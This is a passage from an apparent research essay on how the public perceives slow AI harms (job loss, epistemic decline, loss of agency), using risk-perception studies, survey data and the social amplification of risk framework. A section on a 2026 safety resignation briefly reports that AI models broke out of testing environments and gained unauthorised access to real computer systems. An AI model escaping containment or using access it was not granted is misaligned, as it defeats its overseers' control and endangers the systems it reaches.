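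The estimate comes from the gap between two curves on a graph of risk against benefit. As Otway and Cohen explain, the involuntary curve has four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr gave natural hazards no benefit value, so the position of that point is arbitrary. The position of the electric power point is also uncertain, because Starr put its benefit at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen show that another method gives about $100.

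There is also a mathematical problem. In the curves that Otway and Cohen fitted, voluntary and involuntary risk rise with different powers of the benefit *B*, so the ratio between them depends on the benefit:

voluntary risk / involuntary risk ∝ *B*^1.8 / *B*^6 = *B*^(−4.2)

Doubling the benefit would divide the ratio by about 18, and the ratio is 1 where the curves cross, so no single number can describe the gap. Otway and Cohen call any numerical relationship speculative, but they accept that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure matter to people.

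Starr's categories are also debatable. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), the 2013 respondents rated motor vehicles at 3.04 and commercial aviation at 2.88, so they considered both more voluntary than not. Slovic and colleagues point out that people also tend to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known, and either quality might explain why people accept them.

The direction of Starr's claim is still plausible. Job loss is high on involuntary exposure because nobody in the insurance office, and none of the job seekers who would have filled its vacancies, chose to have fewer of them. Loss of agency is also high because an applicant who needs housing benefit cannot take the claim to another office, even though officials chose to use the AI system. Epistemic decline is low because users choose to ask the assistant. People may therefore tolerate more epistemic decline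 than job loss, but Starr's figure is no guide to how much more.

### Control over one answer and over the combined result

People usually have some control over the risks they choose, but not always. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, some Formula 1 drivers complained in 2026 that AI now influences how their engines deploy power. They race voluntarily but feel less in control of the car.

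Researchers have also meant different things by control. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked how far "you, by personal skill or diligence" could avoid death or serious injury. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) describes an older scale on which respondents judged whether proper action could reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. The scale didn't specify whose action. McDaniels and colleagues asked about "people's ability to control" a hazard's impact on nature.

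Whether people rate epistemic decline as controllable could depend on whether the question asks about the risk to "you" or to society. Anyone who uses an AI assistant to check a claim can close the conversation and read the original source, so they would probably rate the risk to themselves as controllable. But whether a society still has enough people who check claims depends on millions of such decisions, and each user controls only their own, so the same person could reasonably rate the risk to society as uncontrollable.

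McDaniels and colleagues found a similar split between causes and consequences in a study of risks to nature. Students rated two consumer products, the gases these products released, and the resulting damage to the ozone layer. The avoidability score in the table combines ratings of control, avoidability, available alternatives and scope for regulation.

| Item | Overall risk to nature (−3 to 3) | Avoidability score |
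|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Aerosol cans | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Emission of ozone-depleting gases | 2.22 | 0.84 |
| Depletion of the ozone layer | 2.51 | 0.11 |

The students considered the damage much riskier and much harder to avoid than either product. Survey respondents might likewise see "using an AI assistant" as a mild, controllable risk but "a society in which few people can check a claim" as a serious one that nobody controls.

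The split is less sharp for the other two harms. Job loss is mixed, because a skilled clerk may keep a job but can't decide how many jobs the company offers. Loss of agency is high under any of the wordings, because an applicant's skill makes little difference to the AI system's decision, and the council no longer understands the rules. The students in the ecological study placed the closest item, "increasing reliance on technology", among the ten least avoidable of the 65 items, along with earthquakes, floods and capitalism.

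People seem to feel little control over AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, most Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* puts the figure at 57 percent and adds that 61 percent want more control. Since people can usually decide whether to open a chatbot, many respondents were probably thinking of AI that employers, companies and public offices use on them. The question is about whether AI is used, so it measures involuntary exposure as much as lack of control.

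Neither figure shows whether respondents think society could control AI. Questions about control need to separate the personal level from the societal one, as Pew Research Center does for AI's expected effects in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults.

Whether lack of control makes a hazard seem riskier is less clear. In the 2013 ratings, less controllable hazards were more dreaded (a correlation of −0.70 between control and dread). But when Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted perceived risk from all nine qualities together, a one-point rise in controllability went with a 14.7-point rise in perceived risk, on a scale where the riskiest item scored 77. Most people would expect the opposite. Handguns and smoking, which respondents considered both controllable and very risky, may partly explain this result. The estimate is also fragile because it comes from only thirty hazards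 and control was closely correlated with voluntariness (−0.80).

In the ecological study, the four qualities in the avoidability score correlated only weakly with overall risk to nature (between −0.22 and 0.21). McDaniels and colleagues suggest that people may see environmental risks as hard to manage because these risks result from billions of individual decisions. The same could be true of epistemic decline. Lack of control therefore seems a better guide to a harm's position on the dread axis than to how risky people will say it is.

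### Fairness and future generations

Fairness, or equity, concerns whether the people exposed to a risk are the same people who receive the benefits. If they aren't, the people harmed have a grievance and no compensation. Job loss is high on unfairness because the insurance company saves the wages, while the people it would have hired bear the cost. Some qualitative evidence suggests that people see it this way. The Foundation for American Innovation describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was moving power from workers like them to companies and employers.

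Epistemic decline rates low because the person who loses the habit of checking also gets the quick answers. Friends and voters who depend on that person's judgment may suffer too, but they are less visible. Loss of agency has a mixed rating. The housing benefit office's system saves taxpayers money and may give many applicants a faster decision, but the harm falls mainly on applicants it wrongly refuses.

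On the future generations scale, respondents judge how much present use of a technology threatens people who come later. Loss of agency is high on this scale because later generations could inherit public offices that no human knows how to run. Job loss and epistemic decline are mixed. The young people who cannot find a first job are already alive, and their children may find different work. Parents who never check claims are unlikely to teach their children to do it well, but schools still could.

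These placements assume that people think about future generations. Respondents in the open-ended survey about industrial facilities did not mention future generations, so a rating scale could prompt concern that plays little part in people's everyday view of AI.

### Whether people can reduce the risk, and whether it is growing

A risk presumably seems less threatening if someone knows how to reduce it. The housing benefit office could have reversed any step when it took it, but reversal gets harder as the officials who understood the old procedure leave, so loss of agency rates high on difficulty of reduction. Job loss and epistemic decline are mixed on this measure. Governments can pay for retraining, though companies still gain by leaving posts empty. Schools can teach people to check sources, but users still save time by not checking.

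In the 2026 Pew survey, reported by The Next Web (2026), 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that US companies could develop it responsibly. This suggests that people would rate harms from AI as hard to reduce, though they might have more confidence in a school or a trade union than in the federal government.

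Harms that many people cause can sometimes be controlled. Fox-Glassman and Weber mention that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to international regulation of the gases in spray cans, and the cans became much less harmful to the environment. Perceptions seem to have followed, since respondents in 2013 rated spray cans as less catastrophic than respondents had in 1978.

The last scale covers whether a risk is increasing. People may judge a growing risk by where they expect it to lead as well as by its present size. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58 percent of 1,741 US voters said AI had made their life noticeably different from a few years earlier, and 34 percent said it had not yet. This is weak evidence of a growing risk, because a noticeable change can be an improvement.

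Job loss is probably high on this scale because AI-related layoffs have been in the news, even if gradual job loss has not. Loss of agency is mixed, since people may notice more automated decisions without noticing that officials have stopped reading them. Epistemic decline is also mixed, because users see how often they consult an assistant but have no measure of a fading skill, though they may notice it in others. In the Pew figures in The Verge Today, 57 percent of adults under 30 and 46 percent of those over 65 were highly concerned that AI would erode people's abilities. That question was about people in general, and respondents may have been less worried about their own abilities.

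### Which qualities predict dread and perceived risk

Turning the eight placements for each harm into a prediction requires weighting some qualities more than others. Gregory and Mendelsohn estimated their weights with data that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein collected in 1978 and 1979, in which 175 people rated 90 hazards. They left out six hazards, including terrorism and warfare, because these are inherently dangerous and outside the usual work of risk managers. For the remaining 84, they predicted average dread and average perceived risk from six qualities, along with expected deaths and two kinds of benefit.

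After they dropped voluntariness, newness and fairness, which made no significant difference, the standardised coefficients were as follows.

| Predictor | Dread | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Timing of effects | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| Expected deaths in an average year | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Economic benefit to society | −0.28 | −0.14 |
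| Personal pleasure | −0.38 | −0.19 |

A hazard rated one standard deviation higher on threat to future generations, but otherwise alike, has a predicted dread 0.57 standard deviations higher. The six predictors explained 74 percent of the variance in dread and 81 percent in perceived risk.

Expected deaths hardly affected dread but clearly affected perceived risk, so dread and perceived risk are not interchangeable. Voluntariness had a coefficient of 0.39 for dread on its own, but only −0.03 in the full model. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that it stands in for factors such as fairness or personal benefit, which is a further problem for Starr's estimate. The timing result is hard to interpret because Gregory and Mendelsohn associate more dread with more immediate effects, but the scale they print runs from immediate to delayed, so the positive coefficient would mean more dread for delayed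 effects.

The weight of future generations in predicting dread is somewhat uncertain. When Gregory and Mendelsohn reduced each seven-point scale to three levels, the coefficient for future generations in the full model fell from 0.45 to 0.24, while the coefficient for fairness rose from 0.14 to 0.25 and became significant. In a separate factor analysis, threat to future generations belonged to the same factor as personal benefits, so the regression may not fully separate their effects. Gregory and Mendelsohn also left control out of the model because they wanted qualities that a risk manager could change, and they thought beliefs about control depended mostly on the type of hazard.

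The negative coefficients for benefits matter for AI because they suggest that people subtract some of a technology's benefit when they rate its risk. Suppose epistemic decline were one standard deviation above average on both threat to future generations and personal pleasure, and average on everything else. Its predicted dread would be 0.57 − 0.38 = 0.19 standard deviations above average, and its predicted perceived risk would be 0.77 − 0.19 = 0.58 above. The pleasure of using an AI assistant would cancel most of the extra dread but only a quarter of the extra perceived risk.

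Personal pleasure lowered the perceived risk of technologies much more than that of products or activities. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that people may undervalue the benefits of things they do not use, and may distrust things that third parties such as corporations control. On that view, people would rate an AI assistant they use every day as less risky than a system that an insurance office uses instead of filling vacancies, even if the technology were the same.

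Fox-Glassman and Weber, by contrast, found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their thirty hazards. But they had different people rate risk and benefit, and told the risk group to ignore benefits. This may have prevented the effect Gregory and Mendelsohn found, in which people subtract benefits when they rate risk.

The predictions for the three harms therefore depend on which study is the better guide. If felt dread and fatality predict perceived risk best, as in the simple correlations across thirty hazards, all three harms should be rated as modest risks, with job loss slightly higher than the others. If threat to future generations predicts it best, loss of agency should be rated highest. Epistemic decline is unlikely to be rated highest in either case, because it is low on felt dread and fatality and has the most obvious personal benefit.

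### Questions about harms that do not kill

A more basic problem with all these predictions is that the standard questions are about death. The scales for delay, control, catastrophic potential and severity all refer to it, and so does the question about overall risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber, following the 1978 wording, told respondents to "consider the risk of dying".

Respondents who followed that instruction would have to put job loss near the bottom of the list, however much it worried them, while any who ignored it would be answering a different question. The average of the two kinds of answer would be hard to interpret, and readers could not conclude from a low score that people considered job loss a minor risk.

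McDaniels and colleagues faced the same difficulty with risks to nature, where the harm may fall on a wetland or a species. To develop new scales, they held four focus groups, whose members included environmental managers, activists, service workers, academics and a high school English class. Participants discussed what threatened natural environments and what made one threat worse than another. The researchers then combined their notes, removed duplicates and wrote 31 scales, including one for overall risk.

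Some of the old scales had to be adapted to a new subject. The delay scale, for example, became a question about how soon effects on nature might appear. Several scales for destructiveness, species loss and suffering replaced the fatality scale. Other scales were new, including ones for how well nature adapts to the harm, whether it could recover, and how far the harm infringes the rights of other species.

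The measure of felt dread changed the most. Focus group members talked about sadness, anger, disgust and frustration, and some came close to tears, but nobody mentioned personal fear. The researchers therefore asked about negative emotion in general, with anger, fear and disgust as examples. Average ratings on this scale correlated at 0.90 or higher with overall risk to nature. A conventional dread scale might have missed most of that feeling, and it would also miss the anger of a refused applicant.

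The five dimensions behind the ratings accounted for these shares of the variance before rotation:

- *Impact on species* (56 percent): loss of species, suffering of animals and plants, destructiveness, and most of the negative emotion.
- *Human benefits* (18 percent): benefits to society and to the respondent.
- *Impact on humans* (9 percent): the number of people affected, the area affected and the risk to health.
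- *Avoidability* (5 percent): control, alternatives and regulation.
- *Knowledge of impacts* (3 percent): how well people can observe, predict and understand the effects.

Of the five dimensions, knowledge of impacts resembles unknown risk, but there is no separate dread dimension. Emotion was mostly associated with damage. If people judged slow AI harms in the same way, the position of those harms on dread risk would partly reflect a structure that people do not use for them. The evidence for the five dimensions is limited, though, because all 68 respondents were students at one Canadian university.

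Researchers could rebuild the scales for slow AI harms along similar lines. Equivalent questions might read as follows.

| Quality | Job loss | Epistemic decline | Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, in place of fatality | How much worse off would a typical worker be without this kind of job? | How badly would people misjudge things that matter to them? | How little say would people have in decisions that affect them? |
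| Personal control | Could you, through skill or effort, keep or find suitable work? | Could you, through skill or effort, still find out what is true? | Could you get a decision about yourself changed? |
| Collective control | Could society limit the loss of jobs? | Could society keep reliable ways of checking claims? | Could society take these decisions back from AI systems? |
| Recovery | If the jobs went, could similar ones return? | If people stopped checking claims, could they relearn how? | If officials forgot how to decide, could they relearn how? |
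| Negative emotion | How much anger, fear or sadness do you feel about jobs disappearing in this way? | How much do you feel about people losing the ability to check claims? | How much do you feel about AI systems taking over these decisions? |

The overall question would need to be about serious harm to people's lives instead of the risk of dying. The scales for voluntariness, fairness and threat to future generations could keep nearly their present wording because they do not mention death.

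New wording would make the results no longer comparable with the old map, so respondents would also have to rate some familiar hazards, such as nuclear power, smoking and bicycles, on the new scales. The questionnaire would have to be short. Each student in the ecological study rated 65 items on 31 scales, which meant about 2,000 ratings and took two to three hours. Rating 20 hazards on 10 scales would require only 200 ratings.

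## Novelty, delay and the absence of a warning event

The table shows how the three harms rate on the five qualities of unknown risk. A "high" rating means the quality should push the harm towards the unknown end. Like the dread ratings, these are inferences from how each harm works.

| Quality | Job loss | Epistemic decline | Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not observable | mixed | high | high |
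| Unknown to those exposed | mixed | high | high |
| Unknown to science | high | high | high |
| New | mixed | mixed | high |
| Delayed in effect | high | high | high |

Job loss is the least unknown of the three harms. The remaining clerks in the insurance office can see the empty desks, although job seekers cannot see a vacancy the manager never advertised. Epistemic decline is harder to observe because there is no visible moment when a person loses the habit of checking. In the housing benefit office, the applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the official read the file, because it carries the official's name either way.

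People seem to notice mainly the AI failures that appear on the screen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. In one, the chatbot suggests a recipe containing nuts to a user who asked for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. The gradual loss of a skill also doesn't show in the output.

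People affected by epistemic decline may also think they are becoming better informed. In the 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 28 percent of US adults said that chatbots made them better informed, and only 5 percent said that chatbots made them less informed. Most of that 28 percent may be right, but someone who had become worse at checking claims would probably give the same answer as someone who had not. Job loss is different because most Americans already expect it, though a particular job seeker may not be able to tell whether a post disappeared because of AI.

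All three harms rate high on being unknown to science. Economists can measure the fall in the number of young workers but disagree about whether AI explains it. The evidence on checking comes from small, short studies, and the case for a general loss of agency is mostly theoretical. All three also rate high on delay because their effects add up over years, though a school leaver who cannot find a first job feels part of the harm immediately. Loss of agency rates high on newness. The other two rate lower because workers feared replacement by machines long before AI, and the AI assistants behind epistemic decline are becoming everyday tools.

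### Familiar tools with unfamiliar effects

Newness is the quality most likely to fade. But a clerk can get used to an AI system without learning anything about how many clerks the company will employ in ten years. The technology can therefore become familiar while its long-run effects stay unknown, and researchers who ask survey respondents only whether "AI" is new would miss this difference.

Some researchers expect familiarity to reduce perceived risk. *AGI imagined*, an article about AI with general human-level abilities, argues that people will come to see AI as ordinary infrastructure and that repeated good experiences will build trust. The article assumes that the dangers of AI do not materialise in the meantime. It also predicts that people who feel safer will allow AI systems more autonomy. If so, loss of agency could accelerate, because each time people handed decisions to AI without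 incident, handing over more would seem safer.

Recent evidence gives this prediction only limited support. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers 64 studies of AI built for specific tasks, identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as among the key factors in perceived risk. It also finds little systematic research on how these perceptions form, so it is unclear whether using AI reduces worry or people who worry less use it more.

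In the United States, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center, although the question changed slightly. Concern about AI hardly moved over the same period. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life:

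| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Concern rose most between 2022 and 2023, just after the launch of ChatGPT, when the technology was newest to the public. The national figure has stayed almost flat since then only because a 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 offset a 13-point rise among adults under 30. The fall is what one would expect if the older group were getting used to AI.

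The rise in concern among young adults fits poorly with the familiarity hypothesis, because adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57 against 28 percent). But young adults are also the ones looking for first jobs, and their worry about work may outweigh any calming effect of use. National figures are not detailed enough to separate these two effects. If using a chatbot made a person 20 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned, the additional 16 percent of adults who used one by 2026 would lower the national figure by only about 3 points (0.16 × 20), and other influences could easily cancel that.

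Data on individuals are more useful, and they show little effect of exposure. Khan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, analysed a 2024 survey of 8,065 employees in 27 EU countries. Exposure to AI at work explained 0.2 percent of the variation in how threatening employees found AI, and the relationship was unreliable once the researchers allowed for similarities between people in the same country. The survey measured how often algorithms carried out management tasks in the workplace, so these employees were more like the benefit applicant, who is subject to a system, than like someone who chooses to use a chatbot.

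Familiarity may also have two parts, knowledge and use, that affect attitudes differently. Li and colleagues describe earlier research on ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Daily use might therefore make an assistant more attractive without users learning about its long-run effects.

### Why an unknown harm may cause little concern

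*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically highly novel and seen as hard to control, and associates both traits with higher perceived risk. The evidence for the link with novelty is weak, since the Italian workers who found generative AI less familiar did not rate it as riskier.

One reason may be that people cannot worry about a harm they have not noticed. A questionnaire obscures this problem because respondents read the name of the hazard before they rate it.

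People can also interpret a lack of scientific knowledge in different ways. One person hears that researchers don't know what AI will do to jobs and imagines the worst, while another concludes that nobody has found a problem. Their average ratings could easily show no relationship between scientific uncertainty and perceived risk.

Delay is ambiguous in a similar way, since it can make a threat feel remote. In the 2013 ratings, respondents considered the effects of X-rays more delayed than those of nuclear power but dreaded X-rays much less. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by universities in Zurich. Participants were more concerned about immediate risks, such as job loss and discrimination, than about a future in which AI threatens humanity. The two kinds of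 risk differ in plausibility as well as timing, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of delay. They also present job loss as a current problem, and people might react less strongly to a fall in hiring spread over twenty years.

Some older hazards have been in this position for decades. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) lists indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, among the well-documented hazards that attract relatively little public interest. Householders mostly ignore radon, which has most of the qualities of an unknown risk. Nobody can see or smell it, and the cancers it causes take years to develop.

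### Signal potential and Three Mile Island

Unknown risk seems to matter more once something has gone wrong. Kasperson and colleagues compare a train wreck with a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory. The wreck may kill many people and still cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand railways. The small accident has high signal potential, which Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, because it suggests that experts do not understand or control the system and that worse may follow.

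A simple calculation shows why this reaction can be reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in probability, estimates the chance of an accident on the next occasion from *k* accidents on *n* past occasions:

estimated chance = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If a railway has had 999 accidents in 999,998 journeys, the estimated chance of an accident on the next journey is 1 in 1,000, and one more accident raises that estimate by only about 0.1 percent. If a new machine has run 98 times without an accident, the estimated chance is 1 in 100, and an accident on the next run nearly doubles it, to 2 in 101. Few people make such calculations, and they ignore how bad the next accident could be, but they show that one event gives more information about a system with a short record.

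The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, is the standard example. Nobody died in it, and Kasperson and colleagues thought the escaped radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone later, but they also thought few accidents in American history had been so costly to society. They describe the steps by which such an event leads to wider effects, and Three Mile Island can illustrate each step.

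1. *Event.* Something happens that reveals the risk, in this case the damage to the reactor and the release of radioactivity.
2. *Information.* Scientists, officials, campaigners, journalists and friends pass on the news, and each of them selects and changes it. Reports said that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days. The sheer quantity of coverage, as well as its content, directed attention to nuclear power.
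3. *Interpretation.* People decide what the event means. Many could take this one as a sign that the operators did not fully understand or control their reactor.
4. *Response.* Public opposition to nuclear power grew and regulation became stricter. The company that owned the plant suffered devastating losses.
5. *Ripples.* Reactors around the world operated less, and the accident may have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering too.

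The response can add to the physical danger. After the accident, operators worldwide shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. The chain can also weaken a risk instead of amplifying it, if journalists ignore the event or people see it as routine.

Kasperson and colleagues present this as an early framework that still needs testing, and they leave open whether it could predict which events will cause alarm. Their examples are mostly cases where the size of the reaction was already known. An observer can nearly always find a step in the process that explains the reaction afterwards, so the framework is better for organising questions about public reactions than for forecasting those reactions.

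### A chain with nothing to start it

If public alarm usually begins with an event, as the framework suggests, then slow AI harms with no distinct event have nothing to set it off. Kasperson and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves. Journalists have no story on the day a manager leaves a vacancy unfilled, and the housing benefit office makes no announcement when an official stops reading the files. These harms have the qualities that would give an accident high signal potential, but no accident occurs.

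Laplace's rule of succession suggests that the absence of a warning event may falsely reassure people as well as leave them uninformed. Under the rule, someone who has used an AI assistant 998 times without noticing any harm would put the chance of harm on the next use at 1 in 1,000, however much their ability to check claims had faded. Each uneventful use counts as evidence of safety because the formula doesn't account for damage that accumulates unnoticed.

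Surveys built from reported incidents are also likely to miss slow harms, because these tend not to show up in single incidents. Li and colleagues built their scenarios around publicly reported incidents and left out AI systems' heavy use of resources, partly for this reason.

The inference is too strong if "event" means only an accident. Kasperson and colleagues also count discoveries and reports as risk events, though they say these usually belong to a particular time and place. They say signals can also come from direct experience, so a clerk who has watched half the desks in the office empty can start worrying without reading a newspaper. Their list of events with potentially high signal value contains no accidents with casualties. The first two columns below paraphrase that list, and the third adds invented counterparts for the slow AI harms.

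| Event | Message people may take from it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A report that industrial gases are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | A report that hiring of young office workers has collapsed |
| Regulators or company officials resign "in conscience" | The managers are hiding the risks | The head of the benefit office resigns over unread decisions |
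| News that waste has spread beyond a hazardous site | The managers are not in control | News that an AI system built for sorting claims has been deciding them |
| Scientists dispute the validity of a health study | The experts do not understand the hazard | Economists dispute whether AI caused a fall in jobs |
| Regulators call a contaminant very low-risk compared with other risks | The managers do not care about those harmed or understand long-term effects | A company says its assistant makes fewer errors than people do |

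Ozone depletion is the best example of a slow harm that drew attention without an accident. It was invisible, but a scientific report could still serve as a warning, and governments agreed to regulate the gases responsible. Radon and smoking show that people can also ignore good evidence of a slow harm for a long time. A slow AI harm can therefore attract attention without an accident, but only if people notice some other warning and can easily connect it to the harm.

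### Layoffs, deepfakes and statistics as substitutes

For job loss, large layoffs are the most obvious substitute for a warning event. The Next Web reports that Meta and Microsoft eliminated a total of 23,000 positions on a single day in April 2026, and that both cited AI investment as the reason. In June, McClain and Park's survey found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent. The layoffs may have contributed, but because the surveys were two years apart, their results cannot separate the effect of the layoffs from that of other news or people's own experience of looking for work.

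Mass layoffs also give a misleading picture of the slow harm. A company that cuts jobs to pay for AI has not necessarily replaced anyone with it, and the insurance company has not laid anyone off. A public alarmed by layoffs might demand longer notice periods or larger severance payments, which would not help people whose jobs were never created.

For epistemic decline, the substitute might be a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording made with AI, that millions of people believed for a day. It would dramatise one part of the problem, the blurring of real and synthetic content, which *Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) includes in generative AI's "epistemic power", its capacity to redefine how people produce knowledge. But the problem in the running case is that people have stopped checking the assistant's answers, which are mostly sound. They might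 even respond to a deepfake scandal by asking the assistant which videos are real, and so depend on it more.

If the housing benefit office's AI system wrongly stopped payments to thousands of people overnight, that would be much like an accident. The council would probably demand a more accurate system, and with fewer errors to correct, officials would have even less reason to read the files. In all these examples, the event that attracts attention is a sudden harm related to the slow one, and the obvious remedy for the sudden harm may leave the slow one unchanged or make it worse.

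A published statistic can measure a slow harm more directly. Suppose an auditor found that officials had changed only 3 of the AI system's last 10,000 decisions. This would be direct evidence that the officials had little influence, but a spokesperson could cite the same number as proof that the system was almost always right. Statistics about jobs are also open to dispute, as the disagreement over young workers shows. Kasperson and colleagues argue that disputes between experts make the public less certain of the facts, and are likely to increase concern if people already fear the risk. If so, a disputed statistic should raise concern about job loss more than about the other two harms, which fewer people seem to think about.

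### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A resignation in September 2026 shows how quickly an event other than an accident can draw attention to AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were more focused on winning a race than on safety. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within a day or so, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

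Colleagues amplified the message. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This fits the framework well, since Kasperson and colleagues say that people tend to believe a statement more when several sources repeat it. A resignation over safety also carries symbolic weight because the person gives up a job to speak. Sceptics could interpret the posts differently, because they regard such warnings partly as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the posts were a marketing stunt.

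The resignation followed other signals that year. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those announcements had already raised concern about AI escaping control, so the resignation may have had more effect than it would have had alone. Reaching 100 million people also doesn't show that they became worried, and the bill has only been promised.

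Coxon's warning was about superhuman systems that could threaten human life by the end of the decade, a hazard with far more catastrophic potential than any slow AI harm. An official who resigned because nobody reads the benefit decisions any more would probably reach a much smaller audience. The slow harms might still gain attention indirectly, as genetic engineering may have done after Three Mile Island. A pause in AI development would also affect the systems used in insurance and benefit offices, even if nobody proposed it with clerks or applicants in mind.

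## Sudden and immediate harm compared with slow harm

Warning events such as the accident at Three Mile Island tend to be sudden, to threaten many people together, and to be under way by the time the public hears of them. Any of these features could explain the public's alarm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had all of them and were also deliberate. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) summarises research finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks, although driving was more dangerous, and that fatal road crashes increased. This is good evidence that people reacted strongly, but it cannot show which feature of the attacks caused the reaction.

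Catastrophic potential, abruptness and immediacy can occur separately, as the following examples show.

| Hazard | Many victims at once | Abrupt change | Happening now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plane crash this morning | yes | yes | yes |
| A major earthquake expected in the 2060s | yes | yes | no |
| Long-standing air pollution | no | no | yes |
| Coastal erosion expected after 2050 | no | no | no |

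How sudden a harm is also depends on whose experience is considered. A clerk can lose a job in an afternoon during a twenty-year decline in clerical work.

### Fear of losing a hundred people

Catastrophic potential seemed central to the fear of nuclear power in *Rating the Risks*. Respondents estimated the deaths in an average year and, separately, how many times higher the number would be in a disastrous one. The researchers multiplied the two, and for almost 40 percent of respondents the result was more than 10,000 deaths. Somebody who guessed 20 deaths and a multiplier of 500 would count as expecting 10,000, perhaps without ever having had that number in mind. The answers suggest that many people could imagine a very large accident, but they don't establish whether a larger toll makes people more afraid.

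*The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) used nine experiments to test the hypothesis that people most fear losing their social circle, the family, friends and colleagues they are regularly in contact with. This circle rarely exceeds 100 to 200 people. For most of human history, someone who lost the whole group might have spent days alone, with less protection from predators and less help finding food. An event that kills 1,000 people can hardly damage the circle more than one that kills 100, so fear should stop rising at about 100 deaths.

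In most of the experiments, participants read that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people within a week. Each participant saw only one of these numbers and rated their fear from 0 to 10. The table shows the change in average fear for the experiments where Galesic and Garcia-Retamero report it.

| Participants | Threat | From 10 to 100 deaths | From 100 to 1,000 deaths |
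|---|---|---|---|
| 83 students in Spain | Disease in their town | +1.4 | −0.04 |
| 30 Americans online | Factory fumes near their town | +1.6 | +0.13 |
| 138 students in Spain | Disease | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| About 85 German internet users | Disease | +1.8 | +0.15 |
| 90 students in Germany | Disease in Germany | +1.4 | −0.3 |

Two further experiments instead asked how many deaths it would take to produce each of five levels of fear. The median answer for the highest level was 100 in both experiments, and participants' median social circle size in the second was 77 people.

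A general insensitivity to large numbers does not explain the levelling off, because participants rated 1,000 as clearly bigger than 100 when the numbers had no context, and they expected to be more upset at losing 1,000 euros than 100. The levelling off also occurred only for threats to people's own community. German students were less afraid of a disease in Egypt than of one in Germany, and their fear of the Egyptian disease did not change reliably with the number of deaths.

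The groups were small, with about ten people seeing each number in the factory experiment. The rise of 1.6 points in that experiment has a standard error of 1.11, so it could easily be chance. The agreement between the experiments is more convincing than any one of them. But participants saw only three numbers, so fear could stop rising anywhere between 10 and 1,000 deaths, and people asked to name a frightening number may choose 100 because it is round.

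The evidence for the social-circle explanation is weaker than the evidence for the finding itself. If people imagined losing their own circle, those with larger circles should need more deaths to reach the highest level of fear. Participants with circles below the median size did give a lower number (a median of 40 deaths, against 150 for the rest), but the overall correlation between circle size and number of deaths was only 0.11. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people instead draw on a general sense of how large a circle usually is.

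### Decisions about large accidents

Many government agencies assume that society is especially averse to large accidents and give them extra weight. One way to do this is to raise the number of deaths to a power greater than 1:

weighted harm = *p* × *N*ᵃ

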